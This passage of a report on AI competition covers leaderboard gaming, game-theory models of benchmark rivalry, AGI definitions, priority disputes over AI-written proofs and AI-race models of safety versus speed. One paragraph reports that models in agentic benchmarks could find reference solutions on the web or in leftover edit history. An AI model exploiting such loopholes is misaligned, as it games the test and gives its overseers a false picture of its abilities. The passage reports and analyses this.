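| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit, as long as the site has capacity |
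| Retire equal shares of closed, open-weight and open-source models | No such requirement |
| Show models more often while their scores are uncertain | Mostly equal exposure, with more for new and leading models |
| List all retired models | A public list exists |

Arena did make other changes. It now marks the score of any model it tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, which addresses the inflation from picking the luckiest version. A developer that offers a model on Arena before its general release must also confirm in writing that the released version is identical to the one on Arena. This would rule out a repeat of the Llama 4 episode by that route. But a developer can still try out many versions and release the one Arena's visitors like best.

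### Gaming a test with many parts

A benchmark with many tasks is harder to game, but how much harder depends on how it combines the results. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to reach first place, assuming that training on a task puts the developer's model first on that task. They did this for 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, which has 24 tasks. The median model would need training on 13 tasks if the leaderboard averages scores, and on 22 if it averages win rates (the share of rivals a model beats on each task).

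Win rates are harder to manipulate than plain averages. Under plain averaging, a model can make up for mediocre scores on half the tasks with near-perfect scores on the rest. Under win rates, it gains little on the leader this way, because the leader already beats nearly all its rivals on most tasks and no model can beat more than 100% of them. These calculations show how vulnerable a leaderboard is to manipulation, but not that anyone has manipulated it.

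Models can also exploit a test without any decision by their developer. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes loopholes in all four agentic benchmarks (tests in which a model carries out tasks with software tools) that the developer of the Laguna programming models used. A model could find the reference solutions on the web or in a project's leftover edit history. The developer removed the edit history and offered its fixes to the benchmarks' maintainers.

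### Why the competition may never settle

Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, model the competition for rank as a game. Each developer *i* has a finished model with a latent quality θ*ᵢ*, which the designer of the leaderboard can't see. The developer chooses how much benchmark-specific effort *eᵢ* to make, and the model's score *v*(θ*ᵢ*, *eᵢ*) depends on both. The reward *R* depends only on rank, and effort has a cost *c*, so the developer's payoff is

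*Uᵢ* = *R*₍rank of *i*₎ − *c*(*eᵢ*).

The game assumes that effort brings diminishing returns and that closing the gap doesn't get easier for a weaker model as the target score rises.

An invented example with two developers, A and B, shows what can go wrong. Without special effort, A's model scores 80 and B's scores 78. Each extra point costs $1 million. First place is worth $10 million and second place $4 million, and A wins ties.

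If neither makes an effort, B can take first place for slightly more than $2 million and gain $6 million. A can then retake the lead by spending just enough to match B's score, and B can pass A again. B will never spend more than $6 million, which would take it to 84, so A can end the contest by spending $4 million to reach 84. B then has no reason to spend anything. But if B spends nothing, A would do better to spend nothing too, which brings both developers back to the start. At every pair of effort levels, at least one developer would want to change its own level.

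Chen and colleagues prove a general condition for this. Let *eᵣ* be the least effort with which the model in place *r* could pass the one above it if nobody else made an effort. If, for any place *r*,

*c*(*eᵣ*) < *Rᵣ*₋₁ − *Rᵣ*,

so that overtaking costs less than it brings in, the game has no Nash equilibrium in which each developer chooses a definite level of effort. If overtaking costs at least as much as it brings in at every place, there is an equilibrium in which nobody makes any benchmark-specific effort and the ranking reflects true quality. In the example, overtaking costs $2 million and brings in $6 million. If first place were worth only $5 million, B would gain $1 million by overtaking and would stay where it was.

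So the leaderboard in this game may keep changing indefinitely, but if it does settle, the order will be correct. The risk that it never settles is greatest when scores are close, as they are on saturated tests and on new tests that nearly every model fails. A one-point lead, like the one Anthropic had over OpenAI on Artificial Analysis's index in October 2026, would take little effort to overturn if points were easy to gain.

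The game leaves out most of the uncertainty that real developers face. The developers in it know the true quality of one another's models, and luck doesn't affect their scores. Chen and colleagues leave relaxing these two assumptions to future work. A real developer has to guess how much effort would put it ahead, and it isn't obvious whether that uncertainty would lead it to put in more effort or less.

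### Tuning every model before the test

Chen and colleagues also analyze a remedy called tune-before-test, in which the tester gives every model the same extra training on the benchmark's kind of task before scoring it. A model that has already had this training gains little from more of it. Suppose that after the tester's training, each further point costs B $4 million instead of $1 million. Passing A would then cost $8 million and bring in $6 million, so B would not try. The paper proves that more tuning by the tester never makes overtaking cheaper, and that enough of it restores the equilibrium in which nobody makes any special effort.

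The case study tested five sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, and used size as a proxy for latent quality. Without prior tuning, 18 extra training steps could change the order of two models. After every model had been tuned for 3,000 steps, changing the order would have taken at least 384,668 more. The researchers extrapolated the second figure more than a hundredfold from curves fitted to runs of about 3,000 steps. It is good evidence that overtaking becomes much harder after tuning, but the exact number is unreliable.

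Giving models the same tuning also makes benchmarks agree more. In *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) gave 61 models identical training for each of 24 benchmarks. The benchmarks' rankings often contradicted one another before this training and were much more consistent after it. This suggests that unequal preparation causes some of the disagreement between benchmarks.

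A tester still needs suitable training material, which many benchmarks lack. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that one model's accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16% depending on the training set. They propose training each model on the test questions, guided first by a single worked answer and then by the model's own most common answers. This method removed most of the advantage that specially trained mathematics models had over the basic model. A few models kept a lead, including one that had learned from a stronger model's answers.

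The biggest obstacle is that all these methods change a model's weights, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't give outsiders the weights of their best models. Testers therefore can't use tune-before-test on those models without the companies' cooperation. The method also measures what a model could achieve after further training, while most customers want to know how good the model is as sold.

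### Whether competition makes developers alike

Developers can also compete for something other than rank. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models a game in which developers divide their investment among several skills, such as mathematics and coding, to win as many comparisons with rivals as possible. A slightly better model wins slightly more often, so a developer's reward doesn't jump when its model overtakes a rival's. This helps explain why this game can have a stable outcome, while the game by Chen and colleagues has none.

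Developers that turn investment into skills in the same way can end up with identical skill profiles, while developers with different strengths may or may not specialize. In one example, two developers have opposite strengths. Each is four times as productive in one of two skills as in the other, and each invests only in its stronger skill. In another example, two developers with very different strengths arrive at almost the same mix of skills because both face the same weights and compete with each other.

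Raman and colleagues looked at Arena scores for 422 models from March 2024 to September 2026. Developers improved most in the categories where they were furthest behind. For every additional 10 points a developer trailed its best rival in a category, its next release improved by an extra 4.8 points there. But some strengths and weaknesses lasted, such as Cohere's relative strength in creative writing.

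The field also became more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the gap to the 50th shrank by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4 times. Raman and colleagues do not claim that leaderboards caused this. Developers also copy each other's methods, hire each other's staff and buy similar chips. And because the data come from Arena, developers tuning their models to its visitors' tastes could account for some of the convergence.

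When scores are close together, overtaking a rival takes less effort, which makes a stable ranking less likely in Chen and colleagues' game. But the reward for a higher place may also be shrinking. Usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, became less concentrated between January 2025 and August 2026. By a standard measure, it came to resemble a market with 2.7 times as many equal-sized developers. If customers choose among many good models, first place is worth less, which weakens the incentive to overtake that close scores create.

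### Which developers have most reason to game a test?

Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026) reach a different conclusion about large rewards in *Performance Manipulation*, which first appeared in April as *On Benchmark Hacking in ML Contests*. Contestants in their model can make a creative effort, which works better for the more able, or a mechanical effort, such as trying thousands of settings, which works equally well for everyone. Prizes depend only on the score. Competition leads the strongest contestants to make more creative effort, while the weakest increase their mechanical effort without increasing their creative effort, which Qiu and colleagues define as manipulation. Steeper prizes reduce the share of contestants who manipulate, because they make creative effort worthwhile for more people.

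This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, who argue that a large gap between prizes makes the ranking unstable. The results differ because Chen and colleagues treat the quality of each model as fixed, so a developer can only raise its score without improving the model, while Qiu and colleagues let contestants do better work as well. The first assumption fits the last weeks before a release, and the second fits a year of research. A large reward for first place could therefore encourage real progress for most of the year and benchmaxxing at the end of it.

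The evidence for the contest model comes from about 1,500 programs that people shared after 28 contests on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, between 2010 and 2021. An AI model counted the creative and mechanical techniques in each program. Stronger contestants used roughly 50% more creative techniques than weaker ones but about the same number of mechanical ones. This fits the contest model, but comparing strong and weak contestants can't show how much mechanical effort the competition itself caused. The results also may not apply to companies with billions at stake, because Kaggle contestants were individuals or small teams competing for prizes typically worth tens of thousands of dollars.

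The model also predicts, more importantly for AI companies, that if AI makes mechanical effort productive enough, everyone will rely on it and scores will stop distinguishing strong contestants from weak ones.

### Who pays for the test

Developers also fund some of the tests that rank them. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, and the company's ownership of most of the original questions became a scandal in January 2025, a month after it used the benchmark to advertise its o3 model. Most of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had believed only Epoch AI would use them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

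Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI told critics under the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that Epoch's contract had limited what it could disclose, but that Epoch should have insisted on telling the contributors. OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Epoch AI has since promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose sponsors publicly.

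A developer that promises not to train on a test could still benefit from the selection effect by running several versions of a model on the questions and releasing the best. At a score of 25% on 300 questions, the standard error is 2.5 points, so the best of ten equally good versions would score almost 4 points too high on average if their errors were independent. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this.

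Epoch's holdout set of 50 questions, whose solutions OpenAI can't see, is a sensible safeguard but a weak one against small distortions. At the same score, its standard error is about 6 points, so a 10-point difference between the holdout set and the other questions could be due to luck. The holdout set could reveal that a model had memorized hundreds of answers, but probably not that a developer had chosen the model because it did well on the other questions.

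### Effects on speed and safety

The evidence that competition distorts rankings is fairly strong, at least for Arena. None of these studies measured whether developers released models sooner or did less safety work as a result. The closest evidence on speed is how often the top-ranked model changed. Google took first place on November 14, 2024, OpenAI took it on November 20, and Google regained it the next day with another version. Singh and colleagues reasonably infer that Google had been testing several versions at once, since developing a new model takes longer than a day. The rapid turnover is therefore weak evidence of how quickly developers make progress, because they can regain first place by picking a different version.

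Benchmaxxing could help or harm safety. It diverts staff and chips from both safety work and capability research. If it mostly displaces capability research, competition over scores could slightly slow progress at the frontier.

Inflated scores could also increase the pressure on rivals by making them believe they have lost their lead. In the two-developer game from the first section, a developer that thinks its rival is 60% likely to be careful will be careful itself only if it has a comfortable lead. If the rival publishes an inflated score that seems to eliminate that lead, the developer will switch from careful to fast, even though neither company's technology has changed.

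This only works if the developer believes the score. AI companies know how benchmaxxing works, since many of them do it, and they can test a rival's released model themselves. Customers and investors are easier to mislead, and a developer may have to respond to their beliefs even when it doesn't share them. But these false beliefs may not last long. In the Llama 4 case, the downloadable model's low ranking was public within days of the release.

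## Who decides that a milestone has been reached, and who got there first?

Someone has to decide what counts as reaching a milestone and who deserves the credit. This is true even of a milestone such as a proof, which seems harder to dispute than a benchmark score because it either works or it doesn't. People haven't agreed on what would count as AGI.

### Three tests for AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The best models of late 2026 almost certainly do not meet this definition, because much paid work is physical and companies still employ people to do most of the rest.

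In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult's thinking. They adapted psychologists' tests of people to cover ten abilities, such as mathematics, working memory and visual processing. Each ability makes up 10% of an "AGI Score", and only a score of 100% counts as AGI. They scored GPT-4 and GPT-5, and both fell short. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), models tested this way knew a great deal but had severe gaps elsewhere, notably in storing new long-term memories. Even a late-2026 model that could prove many theorems would fail if any of these gaps remained.

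*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that averaging scores lets strength in one ability hide the absence of another. A model with perfect marks in nine abilities and zero in the tenth, long-term memory, would score 90%. The objection applies to claims that a model is "90% of the way" to AGI, but not to claims that it has reached AGI, since an average reaches 100% only when every score does.

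Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a more lenient test in 2023. Their "Levels of AGI" framework rates how well a system performs separately from how many kinds of task it can do. The lowest level of AGI requires only about the skill of an untrained person across a wide range of tasks. They called ChatGPT "emerging AGI", so today's models qualify for at least that label. Yet *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) says the same framework places current systems in "competent" narrow AI, below any level of AGI. A company could therefore call its newest model AGI, and a rival could deny it, without either misstating what the model can do.

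### The AGI clause

This ambiguity once mattered commercially because Microsoft, OpenAI's main early backer, could have lost access to OpenAI's technology under their original agreement as soon as OpenAI declared that it had achieved AGI, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*. OpenAI's board had the authority to make that decision. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had also agreed on a financial test, which required systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profit.

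In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft gave an independent panel of experts the job of verifying AGI. Microsoft secured rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, including any built after AGI. But its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first, according to the terms quoted by Willison (2026). OpenAI also had to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. If the share were 20% and OpenAI's revenue were $50 billion a year, each year without verification would have cost OpenAI $10 billion.

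OpenAI and Microsoft said in February 2026 that the definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been reached were unchanged, but they replaced the terms two months later. Under the agreement announced on April 27 (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI pays Microsoft the same percentage of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Neither company can now gain on the revenue share by arguing about whether AGI has been reached. Microsoft keeps its license through 2032 but no longer has exclusive rights. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyzes Microsoft's business, concludes that the AGI clause is gone. That is clearly right about the payments, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention the expert panel or the research methods, so it leaves open whether AGI still matters for those.

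### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Scientific firsts have clearer definitions, and developers have started racing to achieve them. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI researchers heard rumors that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that OpenAI then put an unreleased model to work on the problems still open, with about 10,000 agents running at once.

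After 88 hours, the agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can produce infinite speeds in a finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Another model spent 17 more hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens. Willison roughly estimates the cost of OpenAI's whole effort from what customers pay for GPT-6 Astra, and at that rate the Navier–Stokes part would cost $6.5 million.

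Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on closely related problems with Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic. They had already verified their own proof in Lean, but Buckmaster said the AI-written explanation was barely readable, and they were rewriting it for other mathematicians. Scientific American reported Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI heard about this work and then concentrated on "forcing", the outside push on the fluid, which most mathematicians had neglected. He also asked whether OpenAI had benefited from material in Codex, its programming tool. Buckmaster says Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI wanted to leave Alpöge off the list of authors because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. When Buckmaster threatened to make their exchanges public, he says, Bubeck replied, "Why would you ruin your career?"

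OpenAI denies using the pair's work. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the two approaches appeared to be different. He also admitted that OpenAI had started after hearing that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem, saying, "We were curious if ours could do it too." OpenAI said it had not looked at the pair's user data. It said anonymized data from their use of its products could have helped improve its models, but that this was unlikely. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reported that OpenAI did rule out any influence from Buckmaster's Codex prompts of the previous two months.

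Both sides agree that a rumor about a rival set off the effort, but they disagree about how much OpenAI knew about the pair's method. A resemblance between the proofs would be weak evidence of what OpenAI knew, because both teams built on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. OpenAI's instructions to its agents would be much better evidence. Three days after the announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, signed an open letter criticizing AI companies for putting competitive speed ahead of verification, attribution and shared understanding (Voss 2026, *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof*).

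### Announcements hours apart

AI companies had already quarreled in July 2025 over when to announce a result. Unreleased models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, just enough for a gold medal. OpenAI had former medalists grade its answers and announced the result on July 19, getting the first headlines. Google DeepMind waited for the contest's own graders and announced two days later. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said the company had respected the organizers' request to let the students be celebrated first. OpenAI replied that it had waited until after the closing ceremony, as an organizer had asked.

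On October 26, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that 3-SAT, a basic logic puzzle with *n* yes-or-no variables, takes at least 2^(δ*n*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ above zero. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, dates the core discovery to October 16, ten days before the announcements.

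On November 23 the same two companies proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the famous P versus NP question. The result concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers like the determinant but without the minus signs. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid. Anthropic posted its proof about four hours before OpenAI, according to the Chinese newspaper report *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026). Anthropic also proved the stronger bound. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) gives the minimum number of operations as exp(Ω(log^(4/3) *n*)) in Anthropic's paper and exp(Ω(log^(5/4) *n*)) in OpenAI's, where *n* is the width of the grid.

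The order of publication is a poor guide to the order of discovery. In September, OpenAI needed 17 hours just to formalize the Navier–Stokes proof in Lean, so it probably had most of its VP ≠ VNP proof before Anthropic posted. A company can hold back a finished result and release it when a rival publishes. Outsiders then see two nearly simultaneous releases, though either company could have been days ahead.

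Researchers using similar tools can also tie without spying or strategic timing. Two academic teams submitted proofs of the same result in quantum cryptography on the same day in 2026, and Scientific American reported that both credited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas.

### What proof checkers can settle

Lean checks whether a proof is correct, which used to take mathematicians months or years when the proof was long. A reader still has to confirm that the theorem in the code is the theorem in the paper, but this is much less work because it means comparing two statements rather than following thousands of steps.

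A formal proof can differ from the printed one. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the printed one, and that Anthropic relied on AI models to compare its code with its paper. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, found that OpenAI's Lean version states the intended result with a weaker but still subexponential bound, and any subexponential bound is enough to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH).

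Results without proof code are less secure. OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts on October 6 and withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code, according to a count by the Xena Project, which promotes the use of Lean. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a tiny share, but one day is not long enough to find every error. OpenAI also left much of the checking to readers by posting everything at once.

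Proof checkers cannot measure a result's significance. By Szeider's calculation, OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The algorithm is therefore useless for solving actual puzzles, but it matters in theory because many results about the difficulty of other problems relied on the hypothesis it refutes. Experts also differ on how much VP ≠ VNP helps with P versus NP. Varun Kanade of Oxford thinks the larger problem still needs new methods, according to 张. Aaronson raised his confidence that P ≠ NP only from 95% to 96%, but wrote the next day that a proof felt close.

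### Why a prize for being first rewards haste

When a reward goes to whoever is first, an hour's lead can earn as much as a year's. Economists call publishing before a rival can "preemption". A researcher who keeps working on a result can improve it, but each extra week gives someone else another chance to publish. Buckmaster and Alpöge faced this choice when they decided to make their proof readable.

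Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, set out the choice in a mathematical model. A scientist works on a project for *m* months, which gives it a quality *Q*(*m*) that rises ever more slowly toward 1. The project has a potential value *P*, the first team to finish gets a share θ₁ of the credit, and the second gets a smaller share θ₂. If π is the chance of finishing first and *r* is the rate at which delayed rewards lose value, the scientist chooses *m* to maximize

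*e*⁻ʳᵐ *P* *Q*(*m*) [πθ₁ + (1 − π)θ₂].

The scientist can't see the rival's progress. There is a probability *g* that a rival exists, and that rival may have started at any time up to Δ months earlier or later. If both choose the same *m*, the best choice satisfies

*Q*′(*m*)/*Q*(*m*) = *r* + (*g*/2Δ)(θ₁ − θ₂)/θ̄,

where θ̄ = (1 − *g*/2)θ₁ + (*g*/2)θ₂ is the credit the scientist can expect on average. The left side is the proportional gain in quality from waiting a little longer, and the right side is the proportional cost. Waiting costs more when a rival is likely, when the two are close together, or when the winner takes most of the credit.

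Invented numbers can illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose that *m* months of work achieve a fraction 1 − *e*^(−*m*/6) of the possible quality, and that rewards lose 2% of their value each month. A scientist with no rival works for 13.4 months and reaches 89% of the possible quality. If a rival certainly exists and started at most six months before or after the scientist, and second place earns half as much credit as first, the scientist stops after 7 months, at 69%. If second place earns nothing, the scientist stops after 3.8 months, at 47%.

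### Evidence from structural biology

Hill and Stein tested the model on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where biologists deposit the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The archive was useful because it has objective measures of how well each structure fits the experimental data, and its dates show when two teams were working on the same protein. Hill and Stein estimated each project's potential by predicting its citations from facts known before the work began, such as the type of protein and how many papers others had written about it.

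Projects at the 90th percentile of potential were 4 percentage points more likely to involve a race than projects at the 10th, an increase of 60%. Scientists finished the high-potential projects more than two months faster, and the quality of these projects was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Hill and Stein's results barely changed when they adjusted for complexity to account for the possibility that important proteins might be harder to work on. They also looked at publicly funded structural-genomics groups, which aimed to cover many kinds of protein and cared less about publishing first. Quality fell less steeply with potential in these groups than among other scientists, as one would expect if competition was responsible. In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein randomly varied how competitive a project sounded. Researchers who thought they had more competition planned to work faster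 and do fewer quality checks. Together these findings make a good case that competition caused much of the drop in quality.

Later teams recovered most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again, at about $120,000 per structure. Hill and Stein put the total cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Teams rushed even though those who lost these races did fairly well. In their working paper *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2023) found that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6% less likely to publish.

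AI companies face the same basic incentive, since they also work in secret on targets that everyone knows are valuable. A rumor like the one OpenAI heard raises *g* and shortens the time worth spending on a result. The numbers don't apply to AI companies, though. Lean can verify a rushed proof, so haste in mathematics mostly harms the explanation and the sharing of credit, but no proof checker can certify that a model is safe. Biologists could repair a poor structure by solving it again. A developer can update a model it runs on its own computers, but it can't recall weights it has published or undo harm a model has already caused.

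### Does a moving finish line make the race longer?

New milestones now replace old ones within weeks, which lowers the value of each win. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) wrote in November that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, already felt like last week's news. OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped issuing press releases and were just uploading papers.

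In Hill and Stein's model, a less valuable prize doesn't make competitors more patient. The potential value *P* drops out of the equation for waiting, so it affects haste only by changing the number of rivals. A fall in value should discourage some from entering, but entry has also become cheaper, which can keep a race crowded. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on Navier–Stokes in September. For the October manuscripts, it gave a model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz.

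A steady supply of new targets helps the losers, who can try again. OpenAI beat Buckmaster and Alpöge to a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up under an outside force. Ten weeks later, on November 20, the pair released a proof that solutions can blow up without one. Having another target makes coming second less damaging, which should reduce haste over any one result, but it also gives both sides a reason to keep racing.

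In mathematics, shifting milestones probably make any single win less valuable and prolong the competition. This may not hold for AI that improves itself, because the first developer to build it might leave its rivals nothing later to win.

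## Does knowing where rivals stand make a race safer or more dangerous?

In most versions of the best-known mathematical model of an AI race, the average risk of disaster rises as the competitors learn more about each other. This is surprising because rumors, hidden models and inflated scores can all make a developer think a rival is closer than it is, so accurate knowledge would seem to make a race safer. Later models show the same effect in some races but not others, depending mainly on how much a small lead is worth.

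### A race that the less careful can win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

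The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions don't affect the risk. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. Enmity, *e*, is how much a team minds a rival's safe victory. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

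Suppose the leader's capability is greater than the second team's by a gap Δ, and both teams know this. If the leader chooses safety *s* and wins, the second team can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. To win instead, the second team has to make up the gap by cutting precautions, which means choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ. Its expected payoff is then just below *s* − Δ too. Overtaking therefore pays only if

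*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* > Δ/*e*.

So the leader can raise its safety to Δ/*e* without giving the second team a reason to overtake, but no higher. Since safety can't exceed 1, the leader's equilibrium choice is

*s* = min(1, Δ/*e*).

This matches Armstrong and colleagues' formula, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) repeats. When enmity (*e*) is 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 20%, which leaves an 80% risk of disaster. A leader that is 0.8 ahead chooses 80%, which leaves a 20% risk. When enmity is 0.5, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses 40% safety, and one that is at least 0.5 ahead chooses complete safety.

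### Why more knowledge raises the average risk

Knowing where rivals stand makes close races very dangerous and lopsided ones fairly safe. Armstrong and colleagues compared the average risk in three situations to find out whether this knowledge raises risk overall.

In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, because the cut changes the result only when the best rival is ahead by less than ε. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the cut also adds ε to the risk in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. These balance when *se*/µ = 1/*n*, so every team chooses *s* = µ/(*en*), or 1 if that is lower.

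When each team knows only its own capability, strong teams can afford to be careful and weak ones cut corners. With two teams, a team of capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(1 + *e*), again up to a limit of 1. When everyone knows everything, the formula with Δ applies. Putting some sample numbers into the model gives these average risks of disaster:

| Setting | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
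|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

If each team knows only its own capability, the winner takes large risks only when both teams are weak, but if they also know each other's, the winner does so whenever the two are close in capability, even if both are strong. As the range of capabilities µ widens, weak pairs become rare faster than close pairs, which is why the difference is larger in the second row than in the first.

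In the first row, the limit on safety accounts for the whole difference between 33% and 42%. A leader that is 1 ahead already takes complete precautions, so a bigger lead can't make it any safer. Very lopsided races therefore can't make up for the risks that teams take in close ones.

The third row is an exception, because full knowledge is safer than private knowledge when rivalry is mild and capability matters little compared with corner-cutting. In the fourth row, which has five teams, the risk is at least 60% in every column. This suggests that the number of competitors can matter much more than what they know.

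### How much a small lead is worth

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. Research involves luck, so a slightly weaker competitor sometimes gets there first. In their model, which has two competitors, the probability that *i* beats *j* is

*P* = 1/(1 + exp(−*m*(*kᵢ* − *kⱼ*))),

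where *k* is a competitor's capability minus its safety level. The parameter *m* is the race's decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 in *k* wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6 and 99% if *m* is 50. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the extreme case in which *m* is infinite.

Decisiveness matters most when rivals are close. Suppose two developers know they are equally capable, and both choose safety *s*. If one cuts its safety by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by *m*ε/4. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, and the added risk lowers the developer's expected payoff by ε/2, because it would have won half the time anyway. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = 2/(*me*). With *e* = 1, the two developers take complete precautions if *m* is 2, choose 20% safety if *m* is 10, and take no precautions if the race is perfectly decisive.

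In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the teams are safer when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that doesn't know whether it is ahead or behind can't expect a small cut in safety to change the result. The same is true of a team that knows exactly where it stands if luck plays a large part in the result.

Revealing everyone's position reduces competition between developers that turn out to be far apart, because the weaker one sees that cutting corners probably won't help it, but developers that turn out to be close cut corners more. When a small advantage can settle the race, the harm in close races outweighs the benefit in uneven ones, so secrecy is safer. As small advantages become less decisive, close rivals quickly become more careful. Revealing positions then becomes safer, because under secrecy a weak developer never learns that it is out of the running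 and continues to take risks.

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge once *m* rises above 6. At that level, a developer that gives up half of all possible precautions gains a lead of 0.5 in *k* over an equal rival, which is enough to win 95% of the time. Even when *m* is higher, public knowledge may do little extra harm. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for infinite *m* give a risk of about 49.5% for these values under both private and public knowledge.

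In a plain-language summary of the work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out that leading AI companies regularly published their results and still invested heavily in safety, which the older model would not predict. They suggest that the path of development was too uncertain for cutting corners on safety to be worth the risk. This explanation is reasonable, but the companies may also have minded a rival's success less than the older model assumes in its most dangerous cases.

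### Losers can cause disasters too

Emery-Xu and colleagues also allow the loser's precautions to affect the outcome. The overall safety level becomes

γ*s*(winner) + (1 − γ)*s*(loser),

where γ lies between 0.5 and 1. In all three information settings, the risk rises as the loser's share grows. Each competitor now bears all the cost of its own precautions in lost speed but gets only part of the benefit, as with pollution controls. When nobody knows any capability and enmity is 1, equilibrium safety is proportional to γ, so if winner and loser matter equally it is half what it would otherwise be (unless it was at the limit of 1).

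This version fits AI companies better than the original because a company in second place still releases its models, and one of them could cause a disaster. When enmity is high, weak competitors take more risks than strong ones, so giving the loser more influence also adds risk.

### Missiles, satellites and secret bombs

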